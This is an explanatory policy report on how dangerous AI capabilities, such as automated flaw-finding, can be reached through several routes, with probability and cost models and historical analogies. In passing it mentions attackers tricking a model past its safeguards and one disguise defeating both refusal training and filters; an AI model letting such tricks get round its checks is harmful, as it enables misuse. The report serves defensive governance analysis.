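# Governing dangerous AI capabilities that can be reached through several independent pathways

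## What does it mean for a dangerous capability to be reachable by several pathways?

Some abilities of AI systems are useful to many people but dangerous in the hands of a few. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Governments and AI companies try to keep such abilities away from likely abusers by restricting chip sales, requiring tests before a release, or choosing who may use the finished product. Each of these measures blocks one way of getting the ability. If another way stays open, a determined person can use it, and the measure may only delay them or cost them money.

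Hacking is a clear example. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of leading models since 2023. The strongest have consistently been models that customers can use only through an interface, which lets the developer refuse requests or close accounts. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as the leading interface-only models released four to seven months earlier. On those figures, a customer who was refused access to a leading model released in January could, by August, download one that scores about as well.

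A capability is something people can get an AI system to do, whether the system works alone or with a user and tools. A pathway, or route, is a sequence of steps that gives someone the use of a capability. For example, someone could get automated flaw-finding by paying for access to a company's model or by downloading a public model and running it on rented machines. A capability is overdetermined when at least two pathways would each be enough to provide it, so removing one pathway does not remove the capability.

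Whether a capability meets that condition depends on the level of skill required. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well Kimi K3, a downloadable model from Moonshot AI, could exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So simpler hacking may be reachable by several pathways while the most difficult kind still depends on a handful of companies.

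### How developers make models and how people use them

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Skilled people bring the three together. In training, computers process a very large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a user's input. Training takes more compute than any other part of development, and few companies can afford it at the largest scale. Inference is the use of the trained model, and many copies can run at once.

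A model has closed weights when its developer keeps the parameters private. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. One common modification is fine-tuning, a further and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to some purpose. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce the other's abilities, and a developer can do this without access to the other model's weights.

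A weaker model can also narrow the gap with a stronger one after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call improvements that do not come from a better base model "non-model gains". One source is more computation during use. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored Gemini 3, which is generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Another source is better tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Pathways that require assets such as classified data are open to few people, but many more can get extra computation and good tools.

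### Overdetermination in the philosophy of causation

The word "overdetermined" comes from the study of causation, where the firing squad is a standard example. Stewart (2012), in *Overdetermined Atrocities*, imagines eight soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Each shot is enough to kill, so the prisoner would still have died if any one soldier had refused to fire.

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. By that test, none of the eight soldiers caused the death, which is absurd because nobody else fired. Courts avoid this result by holding both actors liable when either of two culpable acts would have been enough on its own, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Philosophers disagree about why. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that when two rocks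 hit a window together, each throw is a cause of the breakage, while his opponents hold that only the two throws together are. A regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that saving the window requires stopping both rocks.

With AI too, closing any single route to a capability doesn't remove it, because the other routes remain open. Closing all of them together might remove it, so the failure of each closure on its own doesn't show that closing routes is pointless.

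The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought overdetermination very improbable. He argued that two rocks would strike at the same instant only through a conspiracy or a freak coincidence. Schaffer answers with the example of one big rock. Its eastern half would have broken the window alone, and so would its western half, and the two halves arrive together because they are parts of the same rock. Pathways to an AI capability can be connected in a similar way. Two downloadable models are not independent sources if their developers distilled both from the same closed model, because both relied on access to it. Pathways are independent only when they share no step, so that blocking one leaves the others as open as before. A shared step, in the strict sense, is one that every pathway to a harm must pass through, such as obtaining physical material.

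The comparison with bullets and rocks is imperfect because a bullet needs no help once it is in the air, whereas a pathway has several steps. A downloaded model, for example, is of little use to someone without the machines to run it or the skill to direct it. Access to a capability also comes in degrees, unlike death. Bunzl argued that true overdetermination is impossible because each rock slightly alters how the glass breaks, so that exact breakage needed both. Schaffer objects that by this standard a dog baying in the distance would be a cause of a murder, since its sound slightly changes how the murder happens. That objection seems right for murders, but policymakers often care about the kind of detail Bunzl's argument depends on, such as whether a capability reaches fifty experts or fifty thousand amateurs, and whether it does so this year or in three years' time. A capability may be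 overdetermined under the loose description "criminals will get it some day" but not under one that specifies who gets it and when.

### Several methods, several actors, and routes that open later

"Several pathways" may mean several methods or several actors, and the remedies differ. A criminal group can trick a company's model into ignoring its safeguards, or it can instead run an open-weight model with more computation. Goemans and colleagues consider this substitution possible as closed and open models draw closer together. A rule addressed to the company covers only the first method. If a dozen developers all rely on large-scale training on specialised chips, restraining one leaves eleven, but a rule on the chips could reach all twelve.

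The relationship between the actors also matters. Stewart contrasts the Allied crews who bombed Dresden in 1945 with the Western companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. The crews belonged to one tightly ordered organisation, so a single command could have grounded them all. The companies had no common commander, and others would have replaced any firm that left. AI developers in rival countries look more like the companies.

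Pathways can also differ in timing. Philosophers speak of preemption when one cause produces an effect before another, equally sufficient cause can do so. Stewart discusses Thomas Lubanga, the militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted of recruiting child soldiers. His lawyers argued that the soldiers who appointed him did not need him. But Lubanga committed the crimes, and we can only speculate about whether another commander would have taken his place. Similarly, "somebody else will release it soon anyway" is a forecast that needs evidence.

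*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that occur when developers need less compute for the same result. More actors can afford a given capability (the access effect), and the largest investors get further with the compute they have (the performance effect). The largest investors will therefore probably be the first to discover a dangerous capability. Others follow after a capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in a given class of models, such as open-weight ones.

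It is uncertain how quickly the cost falls. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. If that rate lasted five years, reaching a fixed level of performance would take under 1 percent of the original compute on the central estimate and about 4 percent at the slow end of the interval. Kembery warns that progress may reach a limit nobody has yet seen. Still, a pathway that only the richest companies can afford today should be classified differently from one that will never be usable.

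### Why "overdetermined" does not mean "inevitable"

A capability is overdetermined if closing one route to it, with everything else unchanged, would leave it reachable. It does not follow that the capability would stay reachable if several routes were closed at once, or if a rule applied to a step they share. Decisions such as whether a company publishes a model's weights or a government licenses a chip export also help determine which routes exist two years later. A capability can be available without causing harm, since an attacker with the skill to break into computer systems still needs a target with unpatched flaws.

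But governments could lose the option to restrain AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how this could happen and treats the ways of losing that option as connected. For example, progress in algorithms weakens rules that apply only to very large training runs, so regulators must then watch smaller clusters of chips, which is more costly and intrusive.

"Overdetermined capability" does not appear to be a settled term in AI governance, although the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI systems alone. The adjective is sometimes used informally. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote of a technique for training models on human feedback that it becomes "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes him to dispute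 the inference that work on capabilities matters little if others would soon do the same.

Most writers discuss this using other terms. Kembery uses "proliferation" for the rise of models that are smaller, easier to alter and harder for regulators to see. Pilz, Heim and Brown use "diffusion" for the spread of a capability to more actors, while Goemans and colleagues use the same word for the combined effects of many AI systems in wide use. "Non-model gains" refers to a family of methods. "Marginal risk" is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, such as a world without AI or a world with rivals' models. These terms describe how a capability spreads or what one source contributes, whereas overdetermination describes how the pathways relate to each other, particularly what remains when one of them closes.

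### Where a rule can act

Between the raw materials of AI and a finished harm, a rule can take hold in four places.

| Control point | What the rule governs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The chips, computing power, data or research from which developers make AI | Export controls on chips; compute thresholds |
| Models | A trained model's evaluation, security, safeguards or release | Tests for dangerous capabilities; protection of weights against theft |
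| Access | Who may use a deployed model, for what, and under what monitoring | Programmes for trusted users; monitoring by cloud providers |
| Steps after the model | The physical or digital acts that turn a capability into harm | Checks on sales of dangerous materials; faster repair of software flaws |

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. Sastry and colleagues explain that compute attracts regulators because large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can withhold physical chips from buyers, officials can measure computing power, and a few firms dominate key stages of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models are far easier to copy and share. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controlling compute is "not the whole story", since a small specialised system can be dangerous too.

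Rules on models work well only if developers can find and reduce a model's dangers before release, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that developers can foresee everything outsiders will build with it. They want to keep these rules and add others for the systems people build from models, the organisations that supply them, AI agents and cloud services. They also recommend societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand misuse that no rule has stopped.

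When a rule blocks one pathway to a dangerous capability, actors may move to another that is still open, which is called displacement. They can do this if there is a governance gap, meaning a feasible pathway to the capability that no instrument in force covers effectively. A pathway covered only by a rule that nobody can enforce is therefore a gap, but one that nobody could actually follow is not, even if no law applies to it.

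Kembery lists five developments that could leave gaps in rules built around large, visible training runs: small models, hidden models, models that users augment after training, decentralised processes and open weights. For example, a developer could build a narrow model for a dangerous task while staying below the compute threshold. Even if every large company complied with the threshold, this route would remain open unless a rule on models, access or some later step covered it.

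## How much does closing one pathway achieve?

A government that closes one route to a dangerous capability may reduce the number of people who get it, even if other routes stay open. The size of the reduction depends on how good the remaining routes are. Reliability engineers, who study how systems with many parts fail, have a model that describes this dependence exactly.

A criminal group that wants an AI system to find flaws in software could open an account with an AI company and get past the company's safeguards, download an open-weight model, or train a small model of its own. To show how these routes interact, we can use invented probabilities of success of 0.5 for the account route, 0.4 for the download route and 0.3 for the training route.

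### The chance that at least one route works

The group fails only if all three routes fail. If the routes are statistically independent, meaning that success or failure on one tells us nothing about the others, we can multiply the chances of failure: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. The group therefore gets the capability with a probability of 0.79. In general, if route i works with probability p_i, the chance P that at least one route works is

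P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

where ∏ is an instruction to multiply the terms for all the routes together.

To find the value of closing route i, let Q be the chance that all the other routes fail, which is ∏(1 − p_j) over those routes. Before the closure, P is 1 − (1 − p_i) × Q. Afterwards it is 1 − Q. The difference is

p_i × Q = p_i × ∏(1 − p_j)

Closing a route helps only when that route would have worked and every other route would have failed. The account route would have worked half the time, but closing it lowers the group's chance of success by only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, because in more than half of those cases the download or training route would have worked too.

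| Routes still open | Chance of getting the capability | Reduction from the latest closure |
|---|---|---|
| Account, download, training | 0.79 | |
| Download, training | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| None | 0 | 0.30 |

In this order, each closure gives a larger reduction than the one before. That isn't true of every order. Closing the account route, then the training route, then the download route gives reductions of 0.21, 0.18 and 0.40. In general, though, closing a particular route gives a larger reduction when fewer others are open. Closing the training route gives a reduction of 0.09 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes last.

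Officials who assess closures separately might reject each one as too weak for its cost, even when the full set would be worthwhile. Suppose three agencies each assess one closure on the assumption that the other two routes will stay open. They will report benefits of 0.21, 0.14 and 0.09, a total of 0.44, but closing all three routes has a benefit of 0.79. A government that can close only one of many routes, however, may achieve little. With ten routes that each work with a probability of 0.3, P is about 0.97, and closing one lowers it to about 0.96.

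Few rules close a route completely. If better safeguards halved the chance of success through the account route, from 0.5 to 0.25, P would fall by about 0.105, half as much as if the route were fully closed. A rule that only partly closes a route therefore still lowers P, in proportion to how much it lowers the chance of success on that route.

### Shared steps and cut sets

The results change when every route passes through the same step. A group that has obtained a flaw-finding system still needs a target with flaws that nobody has repaired. If it finds one with probability s, the chance of a successful attack is

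P = s × [1 − ∏(1 − p_i)]

When s is 1, the chance is 0.79, as before. If faster repairs halve s, the chance also halves, to 0.395. This reduction is nearly twice what the government would achieve by closing the account route entirely. To match that closure, a measure at the shared step would only have to stop about 27 percent of attempts.

The formula assumes that a group that fails at the shared step cannot try it again. If the group could look for a new target each time it tried a new route, each route would give it a separate chance to pass that step, and halving s would lower P only to 0.49. That would still be better than closing the account route, but by a smaller margin. Whether real harms have an unavoidable step is a factual question, and the usual candidate is obtaining physical materials for biological weapons.

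Engineers find such steps with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) dates the technique to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. A minimal cut set is a group of events that together cause the failure, but would not if any one of them were removed. Engineers normally want to prevent the failure, but here the "system" is the criminal group's attempt, and the defender wants it to fail. A minimal cut set is therefore a list of steps that the defender could block to stop every route.

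Suppose the account route requires an account and a way past the safeguards, the download route requires a copy of the model and rented machines, and the training route requires rented machines and specialised data. The defender can then stop the group by blocking accounts and machines, because the download and training routes both need machines. Without blocking machines, the defender would have to block accounts, copies of the model and specialised data. Both lists are minimal cut sets, even though one is longer, because dropping any item from either would leave a route open. If every attack also needs an unrepaired target, repairing targets is a cut set with a single member.

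An official can draw up such lists without knowing any probabilities, and can use them to see which measures complement each other and which are redundant. For example, once the defender has blocked accounts and machines, a further rule on downloads adds nothing against these three routes, though it may be a useful backup if the rule on machines is unreliable.

### Layers on one route

Companies often put several safeguards on a single model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and closing suspicious accounts. An attacker who uses that model has to get past every safeguard. If each of three safeguards lets through one attempt in ten, and they fail independently, the probabilities multiply and only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three.

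With separate routes, however, even a perfect safeguard closes only the route it protects, and the group can still succeed through any route left open. For example, the group might be able to use either a company's model or a training route that works with a probability of 0.3. If the company's model has no safeguards, the group is certain to succeed. One safeguard that lets through a tenth of attempts lowers P to 0.37. Adding a second identical safeguard lowers it to 0.307, and a third lowers it to 0.3007. Extra layers soon make little difference because the training route alone gives the group a 0.3 chance. Once a company has reduced misuse of its own product almost to nothing, it has done nearly all it can, and further improvement has to come from somewhere else.

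Layers can also fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues' handbook covers at length common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components. A trick that disguises a request from a refusal-trained model might also disguise it from a filter, and the true chance of passing three layers would then be much higher than one in a thousand.

### The cost of the cheapest route

The probability model describes a group that tries every pathway. Another approach assumes that people compare their options and choose the one with the lowest overall burden, counting money, time, effort and the risk of arrest. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) apply this reasoning to terrorists in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, arguing that increasing the burden of one method of attack leads a rational group to substitute others.

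Suppose the account route costs the criminal group 10, the download route 14 and the training route 40. A new rule raises the cost of the account route to 100, so the group switches to a downloaded model at a cost of 14. The rule has raised the group's cost of getting the capability by only 4, although it added 90 to the cost of the account route.

Blocking the cheapest route can therefore raise the group's cost by no more than the gap between that route and the next cheapest. Making only the download route more expensive achieves nothing, because the group wasn't going to use it. Blocking both routes raises the group's cost by 30, to 40, whereas blocking only the cheapest raises it by 4. Adding 20 to the cost of a step common to all three routes would raise the group's cost from 10 to 30, and the group could not avoid the increase by switching routes.

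A defender of the original rule can reply that there are many would-be actors, who differ in means and skill, so even a rise of 4 in the cost excludes some of them. Suppose a hundred groups have budgets spread evenly between 0 and 50. Eighty can afford a cost of 10 and seventy-two can afford 14, so the rule excludes eight. It would exclude far more if most budgets lay between 10 and 14, and none if every group could afford 14.

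The same pathway may also cost some groups more than others. Running a downloaded model may cost a team of experienced programmers 11, compared with 10 for using a company's service. It may cost an amateur who has never managed a server 60, which makes the training route his cheapest alternative at 40, if he could manage that at all. The rule closing the company's service therefore adds 1 to the team's costs and at least 30 to the amateur's.

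This reply seems right, but the benefit depends on the harm. If each group that gets the capability commits a few frauds, then excluding eight of eighty groups prevents roughly a tenth of the frauds. Excluding them does much less to prevent a catastrophe that any single group could cause. If each group with the capability had a 5 percent chance of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 98.3 percent with eighty groups and 97.5 percent with seventy-two. The groups that a small obstacle excludes are also likely to be the least capable, so even the estimate for frauds may be too high.

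### Where the assumptions fail

The probability formula assumes that a person's success on one route is independent of their success on another. This can be false even when the routes share no step, because the same person's skill affects both. Suppose half of would-be actors are skilled and have a 0.9 probability of success on each of two routes, while the unskilled half have a 0.1 probability on each. Each route then works for half of all actors, so the formula gives a P of 0.75 and a reduction of 0.25 from closing one route. The true P is 0.59, and closing one route reduces it by only 0.09. The reduction is smaller because most skilled people who lose one route would succeed on the other, and most unskilled people would have failed on both.

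Links between the routes themselves, such as distillation from a closed model, can have the opposite effect. Preventing the distillation could remove the download route as well as protect the company's service, in which case the formula would undervalue the measure. Before using the formula, an analyst has to know why routes might succeed or fail together, because closing one route is worth less if they share a user but more if they share a source.

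Persistence matters just as much, because the formula assumes that someone who fails on one route tries the next until none remain. Some people will stop at the first refusal. If closing the account route made half of all groups give up, the overall chance would fall from 0.79 to 0.29 rather than to 0.58. But a determined group may do better than the formula suggests, because it can retry a failed route, and its chance on each route rises with the time it has.

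In both models, the actor also knows every route. Someone who has never heard of open-weight models cannot switch to one, so an actor's ignorance makes a closure more effective for a while. Ignorance on the government's side has worse consequences. If the government had missed a fourth route that worked with probability 0.4, closing the three known routes would leave P at 0.4 instead of zero, and the last of those closures would reduce P by 0.18, not 0.30. Closing the last known route therefore has the high value shown in the model only if the list of routes is complete.

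Finding out how people respond to a closure therefore requires observation. Two episodes from other fields come close to experiments because in each, a government suddenly blocked one route and researchers could compare what happened before and after.

### Airport metal detectors

In January 1973, airports in the United States and elsewhere began to install metal detectors in response to a wave of hijackings. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, show that hijackings fell steeply over the next three years while other hostage-taking rose. They think the switch makes sense because both kinds of attack can bring ransom, prisoner releases and wide media coverage.

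In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) tested for this switch with quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, to look for connections such as kidnappings rising as hijackings fall. They combined it with intervention analysis, which estimates how far a series shifts when a policy begins. After the detectors were introduced, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, barricade sieges and assassinations rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, there were fewer barricade sieges and more assassinations in the long run.

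Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, pooled the results of five studies of airport security, including Enders and Sandler's. On average, hijackings fell by 6.25 per period, usually three months, and other attacks rose by 6.75. The average effect across all findings, weighted by precision, was a fall of 0.96. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.91 to a rise of about 1, so the reviewers could not distinguish the net effect from zero. They describe the pooling as illustrative only, because the studies cover different periods and several of their findings overlap.

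The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* credits Enders with finding a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks. The pooled figures are compatible with that, but also with a modest fall in the total. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, so the detectors may have made attacks deadlier without changing their number.

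The detectors' effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, notes that American courts began to punish hijackers severely at about the same time, with sentences averaging almost 30 years for those convicted between 1972 and 1974. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, found fewer new attempts once detectors and police at checkpoints made capture more likely. But they also found that fewer hijackers tried to divert planes to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Part of the fall that Enders and Sandler attribute to the detectors may be due to these other measures.

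Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, dispute the idea that displacement is inevitable. They followed groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived and looked for changes in their methods, targets and weapons. Some other kinds of attack increased, but others fell along with hijackings, an effect criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. We would expect this pattern if some groups switched and others lost the people, confidence or momentum that their other attacks depended on.

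The detectors also became less effective against hijacking itself. Hijackings increased again between 1978 and 1981, as hijackers found weapons and threats that the machines could not detect. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that defensive barriers need constant updating. In terms of the models above, the difficulty of using a blocked route is not fixed, and people have a reason to look for ways to reduce it.

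This episode shows that a measure can work very well on the route it covers while total harm hardly changes. An AI company that counted only refused requests and closed accounts would repeat the mistake of counting only hijackings. But we cannot estimate from this episode how many AI users would switch or how quickly. CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Department of Justice, cautions that the results may not hold even for today's airports, since four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988. Displacement could be faster with AI, because a hijacker who turned to kidnapping had to plan a different crime, while someone whom an AI company refuses may need only to download another model. But terrorist groups were organised and committed, whereas many people who would misuse an AI service on impulse may not bother to look elsewhere.

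### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make methamphetamine illegally. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the sudden shortage to study how supply affects health and crime. They compared the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug use among people under arrest, and crime before and after the closure. Because they knew what had disrupted the market and when, they could attribute the changes to supply with more confidence than researchers who see only a gradual rise in price.

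The immediate effects were large. The price tripled and purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50 percent and treatment admissions by 35 percent, while methamphetamine use among arrestees declined by 55 percent. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

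Most of these effects were temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to their earlier levels within eighteen. Closing two suppliers therefore briefly reduced harm to health, and the reduction lasted well after the price had recovered. An official who watched only the price would have concluded after four months that the benefit was over.

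Later state laws restricted over-the-counter medicines from which people can make methamphetamine. States introduced these laws at different times, which allowed Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, to compare states that had already acted with states that hadn't. They found that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent, but found no evidence of a change in consumption, probably because the drug came in from elsewhere. A government that judged the laws by the number of laboratories would have considered them a success, even though they had no detectable effect on drug use.

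The 1995 closure is evidence that a large disruption to a concentrated supply can reduce harm even when it doesn't last, though perhaps not every harm people blame on the product. It supports the claim that a few dominant suppliers make a good target, but it also suggests that their dominance is a poor guide to how long the effect will last. The closure removed more than half the supply, and other sources replaced it within months.

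The comparison with AI is closest where the user depends on continuing supply. Drug producers use up their chemicals and have to buy more, so a closure affects people who are already in business. A customer of an AI company is in a similar position, because the company can cut off access at any time. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is not, since the copy keeps working after the developer withdraws it. Chips are somewhere in between, because existing chips keep running but a developer who wants to train larger models has to buy more.

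The four-month and eighteen-month recoveries shouldn't be applied to AI. They reflect how fast illegal traders, attracted by triple the usual price, could find new sources of a chemical. A company that releases an open-weight model usually does so for its own commercial or scientific reasons, whether or not a rival has just tightened its safeguards. A replacement for a blocked AI service could therefore be available immediately, or it could take years if only the strongest models are capable enough.

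## Which pathways lead to the same AI capability, and how independent are they?

Estimating what closing one route would achieve requires knowing the other routes. Someone who wants a capability that a leading model already has could train a comparable model, distil the leading one, steal its weights, modify an open-weight model, or build a small model for a single task. They could also give a weaker model more computation or better tools. Most of these seven routes start with a model that someone else has trained, so they are not fully independent.

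### Training a comparable model

The cost of training a model to a fixed level falls for two reasons. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, and better methods reach the same result with fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown combine the two in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

A developer spends i dollars on training compute. The function f_h converts the dollars into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys more performance each year.

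*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips improve by about 1.3 times a year and training methods by about 3 times. Together, these gains make each dollar spent on training about 3.9 times as effective each year. If it costs $100 million today to train a model with some dangerous capability, then at those rates another developer could do it for $6.6 million in two years. This is called the access effect, because more actors can reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that a company still spending $100 million after two years gets a model that would have cost it $1.5 billion with the old chips and methods.

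Some actual training costs have fallen at a similar rate. Pilz, Heim and Brown report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

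The leaders also spend more each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold annually. A developer with a constant budget therefore falls further behind the leaders, even as it surpasses their earlier capabilities. The risk of misuse often depends more on what a model can do than on how far it trails the leaders. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, smaller developers can catch up completely on it.

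### How fast the cost falls

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, although the fall also reflects better training data. Published estimates of the fall range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of about 60.

The figure of 3 comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and largest phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of general data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a common scale of capability and estimates 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other studies and offers a guess of 10. The highest figures come from Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), which looks at the least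 compute anyone had used to reach each of several scores on a set of benchmarks between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across the scores was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60.

The disagreement matters because it affects how long a developer with a hundredth of a leader's compute would need to match the leader's present model. The last column of the table gives this time for each estimate, assuming that the estimate holds and the developer's compute stays constant.

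| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Stated range | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training only | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | 16 times | | 1.7 |
| Scher, weighted average | 57 times | | 1.1 |

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues leave out improvements from further training after pre-training, such as training a model to reason before it answers. A single improvement of this kind often helps as much as multiplying the original compute by 5 to 30. Scher also measures how fast others catch up with an existing model, which can be quicker than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. The speed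 of catching up is the relevant measure for the spread of a dangerous capability.

The data are also sparse. One of Scher's scores implies a fall of about 30,000-fold a year, and another implies a twofold fall. A commenter objected that the high results came from two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. Scher removed both and got a weighted average of 44, with the median unchanged at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still worried that results this scattered are unreliable. Later models may also do well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. But the same commenter thought a threefold fall was too low an estimate for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the next year for one score.

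Estimates near 3 have support too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about 3 and 4, although one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some statistical models also wrongly assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI notes that correcting this could make one published rate as much as nine times slower. A planner could reasonably treat 3 as a cautious figure and 10 to 20 as plausible for a developer who is catching up.

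Small developers may see much less of this progress than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. At small scales they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after including improvements from other studies. Most of the rest came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of data. The benefit of both changes grows with compute. The transformer's advantage over the older design rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as the required quality increased.

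If this is right, the access effect is strong for a company with a hundredth of a leader's budget, which is still large, and weak for a criminal group with a few machines. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about large models depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data matters too. Better data might help small developers more than better designs have.

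### Getting more from a weaker model

A group that cannot train a strong model may still be able to improve a weaker one. Goemans and colleagues divide non-model gains into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model works on a task. Systems gain comes from what people build around or add to the model, such as tools, fine-tuning for a narrow use, or scaffolds (software that directs a model through a task). Asset gain comes from resources the developer and its testers lacked, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware.

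Inference gain comes from letting a model reason at greater length or make many attempts and combine them. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Earlier models gained little from extra computation. Newer models gain more because they are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

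The trade-off between training and inference compute is hard to state as one number. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models got the same scores on science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Those models offset some of that saving by producing more text before each answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 likewise used extra tokens to outscore Gemini 3. Neither figure captures the whole trade-off, because the tenfold figure measures only the saving in training and DeepSeek's token count measures only the extra inference. Both also apply only to particular tests. A model that cannot keep track of a long argument, or cannot tell which of its attempts succeeded, will stop improving however long it runs.

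Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many tasks the user has. Suppose a large model costs T to train and c per task. A smaller one costs T/k to train but needs m times as much computation per task to do equally well. The smaller model is cheaper overall if the number of tasks is below

n = T(1 − 1/k) / [c(m − 1)]

Suppose, with invented values, that T is $100 million, c is 10 cents, and k and m are both 10. The break-even point is then 100 million tasks. A company with many customers would soon pass it and spend less overall by training the large model. A criminal group with a thousand tasks would pay $1,000 to run them on the smaller model instead of $100 on the large one, but it would pay nothing for training if it downloaded the smaller model. Using more computation per task is therefore most attractive to people with few but valuable tasks, including many of the actors that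 governments worry about.

Improving what a model can do by building software around it, called a scaffold, costs little compared with training. A scaffold takes skill and testing to build, but anyone can copy it once the design is public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes freely available software that reproduces much of what a suspected state-sponsored group used for automated hacking in 2025. A scaffold can become more useful when someone connects it to a better model. Goemans and colleagues think simple additions matter less as models improve, while complex systems of several cooperating agents may matter more.

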